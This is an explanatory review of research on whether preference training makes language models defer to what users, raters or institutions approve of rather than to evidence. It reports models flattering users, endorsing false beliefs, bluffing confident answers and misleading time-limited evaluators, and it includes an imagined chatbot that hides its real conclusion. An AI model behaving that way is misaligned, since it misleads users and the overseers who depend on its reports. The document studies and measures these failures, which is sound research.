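# Do preference-trained language models track social acceptability rather than evidence?

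## The question and what would answer it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this by predicting the next token in a vast collection of human writing. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start as base models, and their developers then train them further, partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. Training on these judgments is called preference training. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), versions of RLHF in which an AI system does the judging, and a shortcut called direct preference optimization.

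A judge can prefer a false answer to a true one because the judge shares the mistake or has only a few minutes and no way to check. If enough judgments favor false answers, a model trained on them could learn to assert what its audience finds acceptable, regardless of the evidence. Whether this happens is an empirical question that is harder to test than it seems.

### How preference training works

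Much of what preference training changes is style, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base, also names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

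The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. In the first stage, called instruction tuning, developers train the base model on example questions with good answers until it reliably replies to a question instead of continuing it. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge answers for InstructGPT. AI judges now supply part of the data, though Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgments for the latest models.

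Judges are too slow and expensive to score every answer during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability that a judge will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each chosen answer. If judges pick A over B four times in five, A's lead settles near 1.4.

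In the last stage, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot toward answers that scored well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences, and strong optimization exploits its errors. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, which still record what somebody preferred.

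### Where truth can drop out

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Truth affects the score only when a judge notices it and cares about it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human judge with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, and approval should rise too if the reward model accurately predicts what the judges approve of. Correctness rises only to the extent that the judges can detect it.

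*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train a second component to answer questions about the vault, using answers they have labelled themselves. This component could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the system's own picture of the vault implies, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two score the same when the human labels are right, but the simulator scores better when a label is wrong because a thief has fooled the camera. Judges' mistakes therefore systematically favour a component that predicts what the judges would conclude over one that reports what the system's picture implies.

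DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, goes much further and argues that the structure of RLHF rewards the appearance of sincerity over accuracy. The paper opens with a chatbot that tells a customer to expect a package in three to five business days, even though it has no access to shipping records. Raters like complete, confident answers and mark down "I don't know", so training selects for answers that look like knowledge. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth, and describes RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient".

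That last claim is too strong. Judges catch many errors, and each time they do, training favors the truth. Lambert describes how developers can build the pairs automatically in mathematics, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. How strongly training favors the truth depends on how often the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which will vary from arithmetic to medicine to politics. DeVilling's argument also concerns bluffing in general, which includes cases where there is no opinion to defer to, such as a chatbot inventing a delivery date.

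### Whose approval?

The more specific hypothesis is about opinion. A blog commenter gave an early, informal version of it soon after ChatGPT appeared, worrying that training on human ratings teaches a model "to express acceptable current conventional beliefs". The commenter argued that people grade a statement by how well it fits mainstream views at the time, and that few check a year or two later how things turned out. A model trained on such grades would keep the conventional view after everyone else had dropped it.

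The testable hypothesis is that preference training produces acceptability tracking, meaning that a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with who would approve of the claim while the evidence stays fixed. The rival hypothesis is evidence tracking, in which stated confidence changes with the evidence while approval stays fixed. A model may do some of both.

The approval a model tracks could come from at least three sources, one of which is the user in the conversation. Sycophancy, the best-studied form of acceptability tracking, means agreeing with a user whose claim should be corrected. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the research, reports that matching a user's stated view often earns higher ratings. Lambert records a related question from John Schulman, a pioneer of preference training, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge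 the answers. That person may reward answers that agree with their own views.

A chatbot can also cater to raters and the wider public whose tastes they share. It can contradict the user and still say what most raters would like to hear. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an essay from a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, lists "over-optimizing for acceptability" among the ways a model can fail to seek the truth. It adds that different chatbots avoid offending different groups, and contrasts Grok with Gemini as an example.

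The remaining audience is respected institutions, such as medical associations, scientific academies, governments and perhaps Wikipedia. A rater who looks up a claim will probably check it against one of these, so an institution's position can enter the training data even if nobody from the institution rated anything.

These audiences often disagree. Suppose a user is sure that nuclear power is unusually deadly, the public is split, and scientific bodies rate it among the safer sources of energy. A chatbot that agrees with the user is sycophantic, but one that corrects the user may be following either the accident statistics or the scientific bodies. A low sycophancy score therefore rules out deference to the user, but not to the public or scientific bodies.

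### Consensus is also evidence

The hypothesis is hard to test mainly because informed people's approval of a claim is itself a reason to believe it. Experts tend to agree on a claim because the evidence supports it, and a model that ignored their agreement would be wrong more often.

Expert agreement is evidence for a claim, but other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and experts are four times as likely to agree on a claim like this when it is true as when it is false. Their agreement raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If an independent study then finds a result that is eight times as likely if the claim is false, a model that weighs evidence should lower the odds to 4 to 8, or 33%, while a model that repeats the consensus would stay at 80%. If the result had instead been eight times as likely if the claim is true, the odds would be 32 to 1.

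| How the model forms its answer | Study supports the claim | Study contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the consensus | 80% | 80% |
| Weighs the consensus and the study | 97% | 33% |
| Ignores the experts | 89% | 11% |

In the middle column, every model affirms the claim. The numbers differ, but general overconfidence or caution could easily produce gaps of that size. The first two models give opposite answers only when consensus and study conflict. Most benchmark questions resemble the middle column because benchmark writers take their answer keys from settled knowledge.

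The example assumes that the experts had not already taken the study into account. If they had, counting it again would be a mistake, and staying at 80% would be right. A study that a user pastes into a chat may also be misquoted or invented, so a sensible reader would discount it. A model's move from 80% to only 60% could therefore reflect either too much weight on the consensus or justified doubt about the study. Some movement toward the user's own opinion is also justified if, for example, the user is a cardiologist and the question is about hearts.

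Calibration, the usual measure of a model's confidence, doesn't show whether the model tracks evidence or social acceptability. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, as in DeVilling's example of a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Researchers often measure miscalibration as expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. But a model that gave every expert consensus 80% confidence, in a field where the consensus is right four times out of five, would be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence wouldn't depend on the evidence for any particular claim. DeVilling's separate complaint is that the model in the trivia example may be 70% confident internally and still write "The answer is X" every time, so its prose can be overconfident even when its numerical confidence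 is calibrated.

### What base models do already

The other difficulty is telling whether preference training caused the behavior. Base models learn from human writing, which is full of things people say because other people say them. A chatbot that repeats conventional opinion may have picked up the habit before preference training.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the classic demonstration, though the models it tested are now several generations old. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Within most model families, the larger models did worse. With the default prompt, the smallest GPT-3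 model gave true answers 37% of the time and the largest 20%.

Part of this resulted from how the questions were chosen, since Lin and colleagues had discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. Two checks suggest that imitation also contributed. Another family of models, not used in the filtering, showed the same decline with size. And when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. They call the errors, which arose without preference training, "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely because the training text contains them.

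The same experiments also show how unstable a base model's assertions are. The largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 20% of the questions with the default prompt, 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and 12.5% with one that discouraged it. It makes little sense to ask what such a model "thinks" apart from the prompt, and any comparison with a later version of it has to keep the prompt the same. (The 58% also flatters it. Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" as truthful, and only 21% of the answers were both true and informative.)

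InstructGPT, which had preference training, scored higher than the original GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. This is evidence against the view that preference training makes models less truthful. It is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis that such training makes them track social acceptability, because TruthfulQA's standard of truth is close to that of a scientific article or Wikipedia, and many of its reference answers cite Wikipedia pages. A model would improve its score whether it had begun to weigh evidence or had only replaced popular beliefs with educated ones.

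Blaming preference training fairly therefore requires comparing a model immediately before that training with the same model after it. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the chatbot has also had instruction tuning and, in recent models, training on verifiable rewards, which a program computes from a checkable result.

A before-and-after comparison can test whether RLHF favors persuasion over accuracy only if the model can also gain reward by being correct. Wen and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to imitate human answers about long passages, then applied RLHF, so the two versions differed only in that last step. Human evaluators had three minutes per question. With a reward model built from general chat preferences, their approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness hardly changed, and the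 share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. This seemed to show directly that RLHF teaches persuasion in place of accuracy. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the code had left the model unable to learn to be correct, so it could gain reward only by becoming more persuasive. When they re-ran this one setting with the bugs fixed and a newer Llama model, RLHF greatly improved correctness. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the original result is no longer good evidence that models act on that incentive in an ordinary training run.

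### Saying it and believing it

Suppose a study does show that preference training moved a model's answers toward the acceptable. Two quite different things could have happened inside. The *Truth-Seeking* essay illustrates them with an imaginary chatbot of 1543, which a clergyman asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. In one version its private reasoning concludes that Copernicus is probably right, notes that the clergyman will be angry, and answers that the theory is false. In another it reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope, concludes that it is false, and says so. The clergyman reads the same sentence both times. (A truth-seeking version would weigh astronomical observations above the Pope and wait to see how well the theory predicts new ones.)

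In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish a truthful system, which says only what is true, from an honest one, which says only what it believes. They warn that if training rewards a falsehood and also checks for honesty, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

The difference affects how developers could fix the problem. If a chatbot's internal estimate is still sound, they might recover it, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as truth from a model's internal activations. If training has changed the estimate, the model has no better one to recover. The chatbot's answers alone rarely show which has happened.

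### Two tests

Two questions decide how much any piece of evidence on this subject is worth.

To answer the question, a study needs to separate approval from evidence. It can change who approves of a claim while keeping the evidence the same, change the evidence while keeping approval the same, or set the two against each other, as in the example of the contrary study. A score on questions where the accepted answer is also the well-supported one does not separate them.

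To isolate the effect of preference training, a study needs to compare the same model just before and just after the preference step, using the same questions and prompts. The training run also needs to be one in which a correct answer could have been preferred. Testing only a finished chatbot can show that it tracks social acceptability, but not where that tendency came from.

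## What human raters reward, and how training amplifies it

If preference training teaches models to side with the user, the comparisons used for training should already show raters preferring answers that do so. Several large collections of these comparisons are public, so researchers can check whether the preferred answers agree with the user more than the rejected ones do, and whether that still holds when the user is wrong.

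### What the crowdworkers chose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with beliefs the user had stated or implied. Each feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. A logistic regression then estimated the weight w that each feature f carried in the crowdworkers' choices:

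P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the two rewards split into named parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though the effect was modest. Other things being equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out and with individual features hidden. Agreement with the user's beliefs stayed near the top each time, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some runs.

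This leaves open whether the crowdworkers were rewarding flattery. Users are often right, and raters should prefer an answer that agrees with a correct user. The regression includes truthfulness as a separate feature to help account for this, but the adjustment is only as accurate as GPT-4's labels of which answer was truer.

### Agreement when the user is right

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or resistance. A language model first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement. An answer that fails to challenge a claim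 that needs correction is also flagged for inappropriate agreement.

They graded 41,783 instances from three datasets, each judged by a different group of people. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public trying out chatbots. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues split into pairs. The main measure, the margin, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last row of the table gives the same difference for the inappropriate-agreement flag.

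| Margin, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement, all comparisons | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

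Preferred answers were more agreeable on average in all three datasets, but ties were the most common outcome. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the margin was much larger on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones. Much of the apparent preference for agreement in that dataset was therefore a preference for agreeing with people who were right. Preferred answers were also less likely to push back on users who deserved agreement.

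Chatbot Arena fits this benign reading less well because its largest margin in the table, +23.4, is on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement was least appropriate. Community Alignment's average is small, but among its American annotators the margin was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and +3.4 on valid ones, although the first figure rests on only 375 comparisons.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. The last row of the table supports this conclusion. They also note that even if agreeable answers win mostly because users are right, a reward model might learn the cruder rule that agreement is good and apply it to users who are wrong. They audited the labels without training a model on them, so this remains untested.

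The grader adds some uncertainty. It matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test items, but when the team regraded many of the pairs with two other language models, the three graders agreed only moderately on which answers to flag. The default grader flagged 42% of answers, while the one that flagged the fewest flagged 31%. The overall agreeability margin was still positive in every dataset under all three graders.

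### When the false answer is the persuasive one

Averages across ordinary conversations include many cases where a rater can easily see who is right. Sharma and colleagues also tested harder ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. They chose each persuasive answer by generating 4,096 candidates and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

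The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Much of that probably reflects a preference for fuller answers, because a correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the falsehood scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

Similarly, crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were choosing between two arguments about someone else's mistaken belief, and the researchers had barred them from looking anything up. Their errors therefore show that a rater with no wish to please a mistaken user can still reward agreement with that user when the argument is persuasive and the rater can't check it.

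The 45% figure is harder to interpret because the difficulty scale defined the hardest misconceptions as the ones Claude 2 itself found plausible. Its reward model may therefore have favored some of the false answers because it lacked the knowledge to identify them as false. Sharma and colleagues also warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

### How a small bias grows

A few points' difference in what raters prefer sounds too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can enlarge it. They start from the standard goal of the last stage of RLHF, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

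average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model, which has usually already been instruction-tuned. The number β is the strength of optimization. When β is small, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is large relative to the reward, so little changes, but as β grows the reward comes to outweigh the penalty.

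For any prompt, the ideal solution is

P_trained(answer) = P_start(answer) × exp(β × r(answer)) / Z

where r is the reward and Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's answers, which makes the probabilities sum to one. In this idealized picture, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already have given.

Now take any property that an answer can have, such as endorsing the user's false belief, and let g be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the others. The covariance theorem gives the change in how common the property is:

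share after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance over the starting model's answers is positive when answers with the property have a higher average exponential weight than answers without it. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when answers that agree with the user have a higher average weight than those that don't.

Under weak optimization the exponential is almost a straight line, and the change is approximately

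β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree. The direction of change then depends only on the gap between the two mean rewards, which is the mean-gap condition. If agreeing answers earn more on average, training makes them more common.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model endorses it in 20% of its answers, and every endorsing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. With β = 2, optimization multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2.72:4, and the share of endorsing answers rises from 20% to about 40%. If the starting model had endorsed the belief in only 1% of its answers, the share would rise to about 2.7%. The table gives the results for other strengths of optimization with the same reward gap.

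| Endorsing answers before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |

This stage can change a model that already sometimes endorses a falsehood much more than one that firmly rejects it, because the second has little endorsement to amplify. If answers correcting the falsehood earned 0.5 more reward than answers endorsing it, the same arithmetic would lower the 20% endorsement rate to about 8% at a strength of 2.

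A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to judges picking the endorsing answer 62% of the time. The Meta data suggest smaller gaps. When exactly one of two answers was flagged for inappropriate agreement, that answer won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and barely above 50% in Community Alignment. If each of these reflected a uniform reward gap, a strength of 2 would change an initial 20% to about 32%, 28% and 20%, respectively. This conversion is rough, because the answers in a pair also differ in other ways and the gap varies from prompt to prompt. Still, a net difference of two points across a whole dataset is compatible with a noticeable change in behavior.

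### Which preferences produce a gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judges accurately, the gap equals the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning such a comparison. This average can differ in sign from what a simple count of wins would suggest. For example, occasional severe penalties for terrible agreeing answers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth it is so bad that it has only a 1% chance. Agreeing answers still win 54% of the time overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimization would make agreement less common.

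Under strong optimization, the exponential gives enormous weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one in twenty correcting answers scores 5 and the rest score 0. Correcting answers average only 0.25, so weak optimization favors agreement. At a strength of 1, however, the average exponential weight is 2.7 for agreeing answers and 8.4 for correcting ones, so optimization favors correction. The mean gap therefore indicates the direction of weak optimization but may mislead about strong optimization.

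Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would favor agreement with a false belief. A rater may like answers that support the user and spare their feelings, even without sharing the belief, or may hold the same belief and choose the answer that matches it. Based on the second explanation, they conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Schulman had earlier raised this concern as a question.

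The conjecture fits the contrast between Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, whose voters are users of the chatbots they compare. The contrast supports it only weakly, because the two datasets also differ in topics, countries and instructions. A direct test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same pairs of answers.

### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics yields a correction. Developers could subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising:

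λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves the share of agreeing answers at 20%. Of all the ways to keep that share from rising, this penalty keeps the model closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, the paper also derives a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

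The penalty prevents amplification but doesn't reduce the 20% that was there before. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and a list of prompts on which the user is wrong. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer endorses a view through selective framing. Developers can compile the list for arithmetic or trivia, but on a disputed question, whoever compiles it decides which beliefs the model may not endorse. A list based on respectable opinion would train the model toward that opinion.

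Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the diagnosis on factual questions to which a user had added a belief, such as that unused muscle turns into fat, and on conversations in which the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. The supportive answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the answers meant to be accurate had the higher mean on the rest.

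They then applied best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimization, with no training involved. As the reward gap had predicted, increasing N raised sycophancy on prompts where supportive answers had the higher mean reward and lowered it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after RLHF than after instruction tuning alone. A before-and-after comparison like this can implicate preference training, but this one covers only one pair of models. They acknowledge that the measured gap may not reflect agreement alone, because the instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more assertive style, which reward models might score higher for its own sake. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

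A reward that favors agreement on some prompts and correction on others would also help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. They tracked three behaviors: praising a text more when the user liked it, shifting factual answers toward the user's guess, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The last two became less common when they used best-of-N to select among answers from an earlier Claude model. But biased praise and repeated mistakes both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The same reward model had opposite effects on repeated mistakes, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimization.

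In that experiment, sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. When Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic ones. It could evidently distinguish sycophantic answers from truthful ones to some extent, but gave the difference too little weight without the request.

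### When an AI judge applies the rules

An AI judge usually follows written criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for pleasant-sounding values can accidentally reward sycophancy. They started with 3,602 values from a catalog of those that AI systems express in real conversations, and chose 20 that seemed likely to cause trouble, including empathy, courtesy and social harmony. Claude then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge was supposed to favor answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

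For each value, one copy of a small Llama model was trained with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts and the second on 36.93%. The 2.95-point difference is small, but all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at almost 6 points.

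Because the two models in a pair differed only in the rubric, this is good causal evidence that a judge's criteria can make a model more sycophantic. It doesn't show how often that happens in practice, since the team had searched for troublesome values. When they tried 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions. Several of the opposite rubrics included explicit instructions to reward factual corrections, but as a group they brought inappropriate agreement only about one point below the rate under a neutral rubric.

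### The GPT-4o rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Later that week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

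OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. Some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off about the updated model, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users in a small trial had liked it.

This is the clearest public case of a developer attributing sycophancy in a widely used product to its training rewards, though it is still the company's early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. The account also implies that OpenAI's main reward had been suppressing sycophancy, which fits the finding that optimization can either increase or reduce it.

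### Telling the model who is asking

Sycophancy can also change without further training. Many chatbots now receive a profile of the user or a record of past conversations along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how this information affects sycophancy in 14 models, using 3,298 test messages, each written for one of 953 invented people. In one message, a student who is about to submit a college essay asks whether the approach is right. The essay is built around a statistic on gender-inclusive housing and mental health that has no good evidence behind it.

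Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate slightly, so extra text alone does not explain the increase. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect shrank to 3.87 points.

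This experiment comes close to directly testing acceptability tracking, because the claim stays the same while the model receives more information about the person who wants it confirmed. A profile that shows relevant expertise could justify some change in the model's answer, but hardly the endorsement of a claim that the evidence refutes. However, the invented people are more clearly defined than real users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect a smaller effect in ordinary use. The experiment tested only finished chatbots, so it cannot show whether preference training caused them to respond this way.

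### The user is only one audience

All these measurements concern agreement with the user, so a model could score well and still defer to other people. None of the 3,298 test messages contains a claim labeled valid, so a model without good judgment could have an inappropriate-agreement rate of zero by contradicting every user.

The covariance theorem applies to any property of an answer, including agreement with the raters' own opinions. If raters choose answers that match what they already think, as Shapira and colleagues suggest they sometimes do, answers that express those opinions will earn higher reward, whoever the user is. The trained model would then look sycophantic when a user shares the raters' mistake, and it would correct a user who holds an unpopular but well-supported view without justification. A stronger penalty on agreement with the user would not prevent that correction.

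## Calibration before and after preference training

Judges who reward agreement may also favor answers that sound more certain. If they do, training will raise a model's confidence even when its accuracy stays the same. Researchers can look for this by comparing confidence with accuracy before and after training, but the result depends on how they measure confidence.

### Measuring confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of "A", "B", "C" or "D". For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of all the tokens, usually with a correction so that an answer doesn't look doubtful just because it is long. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a score out of ten, or ask the same question many times and count the answers.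 If 35 out of 50 answers are some form of "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these measures can disagree. Users see only what the model states and how it hedges.

Expected calibration error (ECE) works with any of these measures, and fuller confidence bands count for more:

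ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in band) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with these results:

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40 | 55% | 20 (50%) | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 60 | 75% | 39 (65%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 75 (75%) | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 points.

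The model answered 134 of the 200 questions correctly, so stating 67% confidence every time would have given it an ECE of zero without showing which answers to doubt. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. ECE also falls when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence stays the same.

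### Why base models start out calibrated

OpenAI published an early comparison of calibration before and after post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. Both versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model had probably not lost knowledge. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the decline RLHF caused.

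In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives 70% to one of two possible answers on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its penalty. They assume that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn.

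More than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, where it made the base models underconfident.

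RLHF has no comparable penalty for misplaced confidence. Idealized RLHF only reweights answers according to their reward. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another, and the reward model, which has no more information about the question, scores the likelier answer 0.5 higher. At an optimization strength of 2, the likelier answer's probability rises to 80%. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, even though no judge favored a falsehood or a confident tone.

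### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of preference training because they started from models that were already instruction-tuned. They asked two such models, and versions of the same models after RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were more spread out before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

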